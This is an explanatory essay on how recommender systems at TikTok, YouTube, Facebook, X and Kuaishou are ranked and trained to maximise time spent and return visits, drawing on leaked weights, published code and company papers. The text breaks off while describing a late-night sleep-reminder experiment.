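# Recommender and virtual-reality systems optimised for engagement, and the capture of users' time and attention

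## What engagement-optimised systems are and why they raise concern

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, using predictions of how that user will respond. Recommenders pick the next clip on a short-video app, the order of posts in a social feed and the row of titles on a streaming service's home screen. Games and virtual worlds can use the same methods. Companies often tune these systems to raise engagement, which means measured user activity such as minutes watched, clicks, comments and return visits. The concern is that as the systems get better at raising engagement, they will take up time that people would rather have spent on something else, or that would have gone to sleep, friends and family.

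### An evening on a short-video app

Suppose a bus driver installs TikTok after supper, meaning to look at it for half an hour. The app offers him a choice of interests, such as pets or travel. He skips this step, so the app starts with a general selection of popular videos. He flicks past a make-up tutorial within a second. Then he watches the whole of a video in which a man restores a rusty axe, and plays it again.

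The driver has not pressed "like" on anything, but the system already has other signs of what interests him. TikTok (2023) explains that its feed treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest, and living in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one. The software weighs these signs and shows him the available videos in order of how likely he is to be interested in them. By ten o'clock his feed is mostly tools, woodwork and lorries. A dance clip occasionally appears because TikTok deliberately mixes in unfamiliar videos, partly for variety and partly to find out what else people will watch.

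Recommender systems use implicit signals, such as watching and skipping, and explicit ones, such as likes, follows and taps on "Not Interested". Older social networks started from users' explicit choices about whom to befriend or follow, whereas TikTok starts from behaviour and tells users who want a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app". That makes it less obvious how a user can get rid of a topic. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested ways of doing so with automated accounts on TikTok's phone app. They gave each account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by having it search for the topic, watch 25 of the results, and then watch every matching video among the next 200 in its feed. They then copied the accounts, including their viewing history, and had some copies skip the topic and others mark it "Not Interested". Both methods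 reduced the amount of the topic in the feed. The button usually reduced it more, though users can reach it only through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video. When some of the accounts went back to watching the topic, it came to dominate many of their feeds again, more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. The study used fifteen runs with scripted accounts, so it measures how the feed responds but not how often real people go back to a topic they have tried to remove.

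The driver puts his phone down at eleven. The app can log that he spent two hours on it, watched about 150 videos and liked six. It cannot log that he had planned to spend half an hour, because nothing he did on the screen showed that.

That gap matters because engineers use the log to build or train a system to increase some quantity, called its objective. The objective could be clicks, minutes, return visits, or users' survey answers about whether a video was worth their time. Two services with the same videos and the same users will recommend different videos if their objectives differ. In TikTok's case, an employee gave The New York Times an internal document, which the company confirmed was genuine. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary of the newspaper's report, the company's main goal was to add daily active users. The document named time spent in the app and retention (the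 share of users who come back after a given time) as the two main drivers of that number. The recommender scored each video for each user and offered the highest-scoring ones.

### Attention as the scarce resource

The economics behind this predates the internet. In 1971 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. As he put it in a much-quoted line, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The line comes from *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, a talk with a panel discussion that both Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) and Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018) excerpt. Hapgood points out that people had been treating overload as a problem of too much material, whereas Simon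 focused on what the material consumes.

Simon also concluded that somebody has to allocate attention efficiently among all the sources that might consume it. A recommender does this. A ranked feed is a real service because no one could look through all the videos on a large platform to find the fifty that suit them tonight. But an allocation can be efficient for the viewer, who wants the best use of a free evening, or for the platform, which wants the viewer to spend as much of that evening as possible watching. These goals overlap a good deal, since people leave services that bore them. Most of the dispute about these systems is over how much the goals differ.

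### Why hours matter commercially

For a service funded by advertising, income is roughly the number of users, times the hours each one spends, times the advertisements shown per hour, times the price of an advertisement. The company can try to raise any of these, but showing more advertisements per hour makes each hour worse for the user, and new users are harder to find once most people with a phone have joined. When users spend more hours, the company can sell more advertisements without showing more per hour, and the recommender is the part of the product that most directly affects how many hours they spend.

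Meta (2025), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told investors in its remarks on the third quarter of 2025 that better AI recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, its text-based network, by 10%. Video time on Instagram had risen by more than 30% in a year, and Reels, Meta's short-video format, was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $50 billion. Meta is spending heavily on AI and has an interest in telling investors that the spending works, so its account of how much recommendations contributed deserves some caution. There is little doubt, though, that it has an incentive to increase engagement. The risk notice attached to its full-year results lists its "ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels" next to its reliance on advertising revenue.

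Subscription services differ in that a subscriber pays the same fee for ten hours a month as for sixty. The company needs the subscriber to renew, so someone who watches two films a month, loves both and never cancels is an excellent customer. In principle, this leaves the company freer to let people stop watching. In practice, a customer who has stopped watching may cancel, and the company can measure hours every day but renewals only once a month or once a year. It can therefore end up trying to increase hours as a proxy for renewals.

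### YouTube's change of objective in 2012

YouTube's move from maximising clicks to maximising viewing time is the clearest public case of a company changing what its recommender maximises. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that in 2011 the search and recommendations team used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. The team then found that many viewers were hopping from one video to the next without finishing, partly because the recommended video was often a poor match for what they had come for.

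YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), a notice to video-makers that March, announced that time watched would become the leading measure for recommendations, though clicks would still count. It compared the old method to recommending television programmes by how many people had flicked past them while channel surfing. In August, explaining the change at more length, YouTube conceded that the old system had favoured videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. Later that year it extended the change to search and summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

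The earlier measure also had harmful effects. Counting clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and a viewer who finishes a video has given better evidence of liking it than one who merely opened it. But the new objective covered more than whether people finished a video. Some creators had begun making shorter videos so that a larger share of viewers would finish them. In its August post, YouTube told them this would not help, because the system was optimising for how a video contributed to a longer session on the site, including the views that came afterwards. On that measure, a video that teaches a viewer to mend a tap, after which they leave the site to do it, does worse than one that leads to three more videos.

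The company also offered a justification, writing that if people watch more, this "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Economists call this kind of inference, from what people choose to what they want, revealed preference. The same post noted that more watching opened up more revenue for the site's partners, and that YouTube, at over 4 billion hours a month, still had to grow a lot to rival television, which the average household watched for several hours a day. The company therefore had a commercial reason to accept the inference, though that doesn't make it false. The inference can fail in cases like the bus driver's evening, when he chose each video but may not have chosen to spend two hours watching.

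### A strong and a weak form of the concern

People who worry about these systems often make claims of very different strength. The strong claim is a forecast that the systems will come to fill most of people's free attention, even if nobody involved is malicious or careless. The argument runs roughly as follows. Companies earn more when people spend more hours on their systems, so they set hours, or something close to hours, as the objective. The systems improve as they gather data and computing power, and improve further once software can generate the material as well as rank it. Because a day has a fixed length, the added hours replace other activities, including time with other people. No single firm can stop this by holding back, because its users may switch to a competitor.

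Each step can fail. People get bored, set limits, and turn against products that they feel waste their lives. A company may find that users who regret their evenings eventually delete the app, which would give it a long-run interest in restraint. If households were already watching several hours of television a day in 2012, then a medium with no personal ranking had long filled much of the evening, and feeds may now be taking some of the time that television used to take. Anyone who defends the strong form has to show that the new systems go beyond television, either in total hours or in what those hours displace.

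The weak form is that many people now lose some hours they would rather have kept. It requires only a self-control problem, meaning that people use something more than they planned to, or more than they would choose in advance. It can be true even if the app is, on the whole, a good thing in their lives. The driver may have enjoyed the axe and learned something about woodwork, and still wish he had stopped at half past nine.

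Evidence for the weak claim is not enough to support the strong one. If a survey finds that most users regret part of their scrolling, we still learn little about whether feeds will crowd out friendship in ten years. Showing that average wellbeing is unharmed would not refute the weak claim, because a person can lose an hour a day and be about as happy as before.

### Where AI-risk research places it

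Researchers who study the risks of AI mention the problem but mostly leave it to others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, and sorts risks into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends, misalignment is harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing it. The fourth area, structural risks, covers harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented. The paper's first example is that AI-generated entertainment and social companions can distract people "from more genuine pursuits and relationships".

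The classification fits the strong form of the concern well. A feed that keeps people on it for longer because its owner wanted that is not misaligned under this definition, since it does what its developer intended. But Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their plan because these often call for new norms and institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. They add that the examples they list may or may not count as severe harm. They are also writing about AI-generated material, and do not discuss the ranking of videos made by people.

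Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that researchers have overlooked two dangers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, addiction and deskilling (the loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine). They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Across all the years they examined, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

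Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons. Companies attend first to risks that the law already covers, and then to those that affect whether customers trust the product. Toxic text is easy to identify in a single output, while dependence builds up over many conversations. Researchers who need to publish choose topics where progress is quick. Academic work also tends to follow the industry, which has the money and the computers. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their own perception. The keyword count is striking, but a search of technical conferences can show only that AI engineers neglect the subject. Psychologists and public-health researchers, who publish elsewhere, have long studied compulsive use of media.

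*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how experts rank this concern against others. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 specialists rated 24 categories of risk, seeing one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The closest category to the capture of time and attention was "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI systems and the weakening of social ties, but also lawyers who file briefs with invented cases. This category came eighth when the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, and twentieth when they estimated severity.

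Part of that gap may arise because everyone could pick top concerns, but only people with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity. Saeri and colleagues also allow that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale does not fully capture. Lost time is a likely example, because it is not among the scale's ten kinds of harm, which include deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and breaches of privacy. Yet small losses add up when the audience is large. If a billion people each lost ten minutes a day that they would rather have kept, they would lose about 19,000 years in total every day, though none of them would have suffered a harm that the scale counts as serious.

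One anonymous expert raised attention directly, under the neighbouring heading of lost human agency. The expert wrote that, on current trends, "cheap attention capture, sticky defaults, and lock-in drive frequent minor harms", with an occasional serious case. The expert put the chance of catastrophe from lost agency at 10%, and attributed it to a slower process in which people lose power over their own affairs.

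## How a feed is ranked to maximise time spent

When the bus driver opens his app, the platform has less than a second to pick a handful of videos from a catalogue that may hold billions. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose engineers have published many of their tests, receives more than 400,000 requests a second and has to answer each within half a second, according to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). An accurate model cannot examine every video in that time. Most platforms therefore rank in stages, using a fast method to narrow the catalogue and a slower, more accurate one to order what remains.

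### Gathering candidates and predicting responses

The first stage gathers candidate posts. X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 version, traces one request through it. One component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, while another searches everyone else's posts. Later stages cut the combined few thousand candidates to 50, and the user sees 35 of them. The other 15 are spares in case the final checks remove some.

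The search among strangers' posts relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model learns for each user and each item. Training moves a user's list closer to the lists of items that the user went on to choose. The software can then find candidates quickly by looking up the items whose lists are closest to the user's. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described an influential early system of this kind. The system averaged the embeddings of up to 50 videos that a person had watched and up to 50 searches, added facts such as location and gender, and returned hundreds of videos (reading notes, *Covington 2016*). The averaging deliberately discarded the order of the searches, because a model that received the order would have filled the home page with results for the latest search, which worked very badly.

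The second stage predicts how the viewer would respond to each candidate. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, including the chance that the viewer will like it, reply to it, mute its author or report it, and the number of seconds they will spend looking at it. Because this stage considers fewer items, it can use more information about each one. At YouTube, the most useful information was how the viewer had interacted with similar videos, such as how many they had watched from the same channel and how long ago they last watched a video on the topic. The system also counted how many times it had offered someone a video they didn't watch, so that it could stop offering it.

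### Adding the predictions up

The platform then has to turn these predictions into one number per item so that it can sort them. The usual method is a weighted sum:

V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Each p is a prediction, either the probability of a response or an expected amount such as minutes watched. Each w is a weight that sets how much that response counts. Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a comment at 10 and each expected minute at 2, and is choosing between two videos.

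| | Like | Comment | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Video B | 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 | 10 × 0.03 = 0.30 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.60 | 1.94 |

Video B ranks first, even though the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. The platform would have to raise the weight on likes from 1 to more than 13 to reverse the order without changing any other weight. Predicted watch time makes up over four-fifths of both scores, even though the weight on a minute is only a fifth of the weight on a comment, because people watch for much of a minute but hardly ever comment. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a published weight until they know the usual size of the prediction it multiplies.

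The model can learn its predictions from the log of what people did, but the log doesn't show how much a comment should count relative to a like, so people in the company choose the weights. They usually do this with the help of A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on live users. For example, engineers might raise the weight on comments for a random 5% of users and compare them with everyone else after a week. If the new weights improve the measures that managers care about, the company adopts them for everyone.

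The measures a company uses to choose between versions of its ranking formula matter more than the formula itself. When Kuaishou tested a new recommender in 2025, its main measures were time spent in the app and LT7, which tracks how well the app retains users over seven days (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). A company that tries many sets of weights and keeps whichever holds people longest is maximising time spent, even if the formula doesn't include it.

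The tests can detect very small effects because the groups are so large. *Divide and Conquer* (2023) reports a three-day test at Kuaishou in July 2022 with over 40 million people in the experimental group. A better source of candidates raised time in the app by a statistically significant 0.096%, or about three and a half seconds a day for someone who uses the app for an hour a day. No user would notice such a change, but a company can add many of them together.

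### Re-ranking, logging and retraining

If the app sorted videos by score alone, the driver might get ten clips in a row from the man with the axe, so platforms adjust the order. In X's August 2026 code, an author's first post in a batch keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. The software also lifts one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to collect data on how people respond to it. A further step balances scores against variety by penalising posts that closely resemble others in the selection.

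Some adjustments enforce rules regardless of the user's interest. X removes posts that contain words the user has muted, and it shows suspected spam only to the author's followers. It also has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, because Brazilian law restricts what X may recommend. X inserts advertisements last, and it may reorder ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable posts.

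The app then logs what the user does with each item, and its designers choose which actions count as responses. For example, X uses a complaint for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, according to Antipov (2026), who draws on comments in X's code in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report on the code's release. A group whose members share a link to a post and report the post in large numbers should therefore have less effect on its reach.

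In the last step, engineers retrain the model on the new log. YouTube's system learned to predict the next video a person watched, using only information available beforehand. The engineers took the same number of examples from each user so that the heaviest viewers wouldn't dominate the training, and this improved results on live users. They also included videos that people had found without its recommendations, so that the system could pick up new videos before it had ever recommended them. Some platforms now retrain continuously. *PIT* (2026) describes a recommender at Kuaishou that uses "streaming training", in which the model keeps learning as new data arrive.

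### Predicting how long someone will watch

Watch time is harder to predict than clicks because people ignore most of the videos on a page, so most watch times are zero. Covington, Adams and Sargin dealt with this by modifying logistic regression, a standard method for predicting whether something will happen. It learns the odds of an event, which are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. If YouTube shows a video 100 times and gets 5 clicks, the odds of a click are 5/95.

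The modification was to count the examples unequally. An impression (one showing of a video to one person) counts once if the person does not click. If they do click, it counts as many times as the minutes they go on to watch. Say there are N impressions, k clicks and T minutes of viewing in total. The model now learns

odds = T / (N − k)

whereas the average viewing time per impression, which YouTube wants to know, is T / N. The first equals the second multiplied by 1 / (1 − k/N), which is close to 1 when clicks are rare. If the 5 clicks in the example led to 20 minutes of viewing in all, the odds are 20/95, or about 0.21 minutes, and the true average is 20/100, or 0.20. The estimate is about 5% too high, roughly the same as the share of impressions that led to a click.

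The same reasoning works for a single viewer and video. If p is the chance of a click and t is the average time watched after a click, the model learns odds of t × p / (1 − p), which is close to t × p when p is small. Logistic regression produces the logarithm of the odds, so the system only has to undo the logarithm to estimate watch time in minutes.

This changes which videos rank highest. Suppose a second video has a misleading thumbnail and gets 10 clicks from 100 impressions, but people leave after a minute. A system that ranks by clicks places it above the first video, which got 5. Under the weighted method, it scores 10/90, or 0.11, and ranks below the first video, which scores 0.21. According to the reading notes, predicting time performed much better on live users than predicting whether they would watch at all.

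The approximation becomes inaccurate when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, tested it by simulation and got almost exactly the right answer with clicks on 0.1% of impressions. With clicks on half of them, the method gave 12.6 when the true average was 6.3. This is a problem for an app like TikTok, where each video starts automatically and there is no rare click to predict. According to the post, such platforms have adapted the method by replacing the click with a rarer event, such as watching beyond a certain length of time.

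Any system that ranks by minutes also favours long videos. Someone who gives up on a 20-minute lecture after five minutes adds more viewing time than someone who watches a 40-second clip three times, though the second person liked the video more. One remedy is to compare videos only with others of similar length. Engineers group the videos by duration and train the model to predict how each viewing's watch time will rank within its group. Five minutes might rank low among viewings of 20-minute videos, while two minutes would rank near the top among viewings of 40-second clips.

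The platform can then rank by position within the group, which removes the advantage of length. Or it can convert the position back into minutes, in which case long videos still get credit for the time people spend watching them, but length is less likely to inflate the prediction. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) describes a 24-hour test at Kuaishou in which three groups, each with 5% of users, had feeds that used different ways of predicting watch time. The method that corrected for length raised video consumption more than the alternatives, and Kuaishou put it into service.

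YouTube tells video-makers that it uses both the average time viewed and the average percentage viewed. These measures conflict because the percentage favours short videos, which are easier to finish. The company has also moved away from its 2012 view that more watching was a sign of happier viewers. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the director, Todd Beaupré, said that YouTube now aims for long-term value to the user and has no fixed weighting. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," he said.

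### Weights that came to light between 2018 and 2023

Platforms have usually kept their ranking weights secret. The best-documented early case is Facebook's, because the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on a large collection of internal documents. In January 2018 the company set out to promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Its point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave an emoji reaction 5 points because choosing one takes an extra step and suggests a stronger feeling.

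Facebook did not design this formula to increase time spent on the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, forecast that time would fall, and it did. The company accepted this short-term loss partly to keep its users. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Tests in August 2018 found that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used the site each day.

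The company's own researchers soon noticed a flaw in the weights, which counted an angry comment as much as a kind one. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's more harmless material had trouble getting noticed. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

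Facebook's data scientists could propose changes to the weights, but management decided whether to make them. The data scientists proposed removing a bonus for posts that were likely to travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook removed it for health and civic topics in the spring of 2020, after early tests found that doing so reduced the spread of false content. When the head of the team suggested going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but she recorded that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", where MSI is the interaction score. Facebook did reduce the weight of emoji reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

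TikTok's formula became public through the internal document that reached The New York Times in 2021. As quoted by Gizmodo, it reads:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The newspaper did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* suggests that P and E are predictions for a given user and that V is the value the company places on each response, which would make the equation the same weighted sum as in the example above. The document itself describes the equation as highly simplified, and the reports on it give no figures for the values.

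Twitter published the code for its recommendation algorithm in 2023, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in an accompanying file. A like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original poster answered as 75. Twitter soon revised the weights, and a reply's weight fell to 13.5 in the new version, which is reproduced in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

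The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* said that Twitter's ranking formula did not appear to predict whether people would pause over a post as they scrolled. It welcomed this, arguing that a system that predicts pauses will promote trashy material that people can't help staring at. The formula still took some account of time, since Social Media Today lists a weight of 10 for the chance that a user would open a conversation and stay in it for at least two minutes.

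### X's weights in 2026

X has since replaced that system with one built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It published the first code in January 2026, and Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The early releases left a good deal out. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that releasing part of the code would clarify much, since it did not show what part X's Grok AI model played in ranking. The release of 13 August added the weights in use and the code that trains the model. Outsiders can now study the formula, but they cannot reproduce a real person's feed because the data supplied for experiments is artificial.

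The table compares the disclosed weights, counting a like as 1 in each case. A dash means the sources give no weight for that response.

| Response | Facebook, 2018 | Twitter, 2023 (first) | Twitter, 2023 (revised) | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repost or reshare | 5 or 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Comment or reply | 30 | 54 | 27 | 10 |
| Reply that the author answers | – | 150 | 150 | – |
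| Sharing by copied link | – | – | – | 40 |

X's negative weights are much larger. A like has a weight of 0.5, compared with −43.2 for "Not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. The system multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that this viewer will respond in that way, and the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. Some users had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and the developers added a note the next day to correct them. A large weight may mean only that the response is rare, which is also part of the reason that copying a link ranks so high.

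The 2026 formula includes the predicted number of seconds a person will spend looking at a post. In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute had been glad to find nothing similar. The weight is only 0.004 per second, but ten predicted seconds would add 0.04 to the post's score, more than a 5% chance of a like does, provided that the model's output is in plain seconds.

The weights also change often, for example to reduce the spread of posts that provoke angry replies. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, admitted that such replies had been leading the system to show people more of these posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as writing that a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts had cut this "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. In the code, the boost is only fourfold, since it adds 15 to the usual reply weight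 of 5 when two people follow each other.

In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick read each release with the help of an AI model and found that by early December the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the negative weight on "Not interested" had grown to −55.72. The first two of the four increases in the size of the "Not interested" weight since August were exactly 10%, which looks more like manual adjustment by engineers than a model's estimate. X has also begun to label posts that try to attract replies, and according to its notes, predicted replies to these posts will not count, though Mick could not confirm that this was already in effect.

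### Models that generate the next videos

The largest recent change in recommender design comes from language models. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. A generative recommender similarly uses the sequence of items a person has watched, and how they responded, to generate the next items to show. X's model also processes a user's history as a sequence, but it still scores a list of candidates by adding up weighted predictions. Kuaishou's OneRec is meant to replace the separate stages with a single model.

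The *OneRec Technical Report* gives two main reasons for doing this. More than half the resources Kuaishou used to serve recommendations went to storing data and passing it between components, which left less for prediction. The stages also conflicted. Kuaishou had hundreds of goals, set by the interests of viewers, video-makers and the platform, and applied them at different stages. An early stage could discard a video that a later stage would have ranked first.

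A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, but Kuaishou has billions of videos and constantly gets new ones. OneRec therefore describes each video with a short series of codes. A model first turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text and sample frames into a list of numbers. It has been trained to give similar lists to videos that appeal to the same people. The software sorts these lists into numbered groups, and the number of a video's group becomes its first code. It then subtracts the group's average from each list, sorts the remainders into new groups to get the second code, and repeats the process for the third. With 1,000 groups at each step, three codes could distinguish a billion kinds of video. The axe video might share its first code with most craft videos and its third only with restorations of old tools. A new upload gets codes in the same way, so the system can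 apply what it has learned from similar videos before anyone has watched the new one.

To choose a video for the bus driver, OneRec would take in basic facts such as his age and gender, the last 20 videos he watched, up to 256 that he responded to strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000. It would then generate, one at a time, the codes that identify a suitable video, and look up that video. During training, a separate reward model scores the recommender's suggestions, and the recommender learns to produce more like those that score well. Companies can also use this kind of training to aim for return visits.

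Kuaishou has reported gains in time spent at each step. The first paper, *OneRec* (2025), tested the new system on 1% of traffic to the app's main page, where total watch time rose by 1.68%. A model about a tenth as large, without the final round of training, raised it by only 0.57%. The technical report of June 2025 covers a wider launch, in which OneRec handled a quarter of all requests. Time in the app rose by 0.54%, and by 1.24% in Kuaishou Lite, a simpler version. OneRec also cost about a tenth as much to run as the older pipeline. *PIT* reports improvements over OneRec-V2, the next version, in a 24-day test. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (July 2026) reports a further gain of 0.37% in time per device in Brazil, where the company's app is called Kwai.

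Meta has also developed generative recommenders. The increases in time spent that it reported to investors in 2025 are for its AI recommendations as a whole, so it is hard to know how much the generative recommenders contributed.

For someone who spends an hour a day on Kuaishou, a 0.54% gain is about 19 seconds. If all of its roughly 400 million daily users spent an hour there, the gain would total more than two million hours a day. Ten successive gains of half a per cent would add about 5%, but the published figures cannot simply be added up, because the tests compare each system with the one before it, measure time in different ways and last from a few days to a few weeks. The companies also report these results themselves, and their engineers have good reason to publish successes. Still, time in the app was rising measurably in 2025 and 2026, after platforms had worked for more than a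 decade to increase it.

In the Brazilian test, generated candidates accounted for 57% of what people saw, but the older, separate ranking and re-ranking stages still came afterwards. The new version had one component for watch time, another for sharing and a third for new videos, and each supplied a fixed quota of candidates. The company still had to decide how much each goal should count, though at this stage it used quotas instead of weights.

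The component for new videos addressed a problem that had appeared a year earlier. OneRec-V2 increased time in the app, likes and comments, but it cut views of newly uploaded videos, which the system would need later, by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. In Brazil, the component helped raise the figure for new videos by 2.09%.

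## How systems learn from the behaviour they cause

A ranking score predicts how someone will respond to the next video. But each video also affects what the person does afterwards, and that behaviour becomes data from which the system learns. This cycle is called a feedback loop. The bus driver's feed filled with woodwork because he watched the axe video twice, and he then watched more woodwork partly because his feed was full of it. Every recommender that learns from its own log is part of such a loop, even if its designers ignore it. Some platforms now use the loop deliberately, by training the system to choose videos that make the user more likely to come back.

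### Planning for the next visit

The main method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time. The state is the information it has when it makes a choice, the action is the choice, and the reward is a number it receives afterwards. A rule for choosing an action in each state is a policy. The software looks for the policy that maximises

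r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is a reward and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters, and researchers call the system myopic. If γ is 0.95, the fourteenth reward still counts about half as much as the first, so it can be worth accepting less now to get more later.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou applied this to return visits. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, a summary of their past behaviour, their responses to the last three batches of videos, and the available videos. The action is a set of eight weights that the ranking formula applies to predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. The system chooses new weights each time a user's app requests videos,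 and shows the six videos that score highest.

The reward depends on how long the user stays away. If a user closes the app at eleven at night and opens it at seven the next morning, the gap is eight hours. The system is trained to minimise the sum of these gaps, with a discount factor of 0.95 from one visit to the next. It does not discount within a visit, because the gap comes only at the end, and discounting at every batch of videos would reduce its weight to almost nothing.

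Gaps between visits are a noisy signal, since people also stay away because of work, weekends or the news. The engineers compared each gap with the gap they would have predicted for that visit. They trained separate policies for frequent and infrequent users, whose habits differ. They also rewarded watch time and interactions, which can be measured immediately, so the finished system is optimised for a mix of longer viewing and quicker return.

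Kuaishou tested the system on live users against a standard automated search for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, the test group was opening the app 0.45% more often, and its number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seventh-day retention by 0.063%. The company then put the system into full service. The live test changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much planning for later visits contributed. In a simulator built from logged data, users returned after 1.961 days on average with a stripped-down version that looked ahead to later visits, and after 2.001 days with one that considered only the next return.

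Later work has produced gains of similar size. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that learns the long-run value of matching a particular viewer with a particular video-maker. In late 2024 it raised watch time in Kuaishou's short-video feed by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. In live-streaming, where viewers can send performers paid gifts, it raised revenue by 38.64%. Pinterest, an app for collecting images, has trained its ranking system to predict whether people will revisit what they see. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, this increased the number of active users by roughly 0.1%, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports further tests on Pinterest's home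 feed, using a system that learns from what users do after a recommendation. Researchers at Kuaishou still use the 2023 system as a benchmark, for example in *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on video search.

A rise in return visits does not show that a system has learned to plan. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a better method of choosing between whole lists of videos, which did not use the time until a user's return as a reward, raised Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure by 0.048%. The method also raised time in the app, where users average more than two hours a day, by 0.351%.

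### The sleep-reminder experiment

A feedback loop can also change a feed in ways that nobody planned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. When anyone in a randomly chosen 10% of users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores. It removed the bonus once a clip had appeared in that person's feed, so each user received at most one boosted clip, in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

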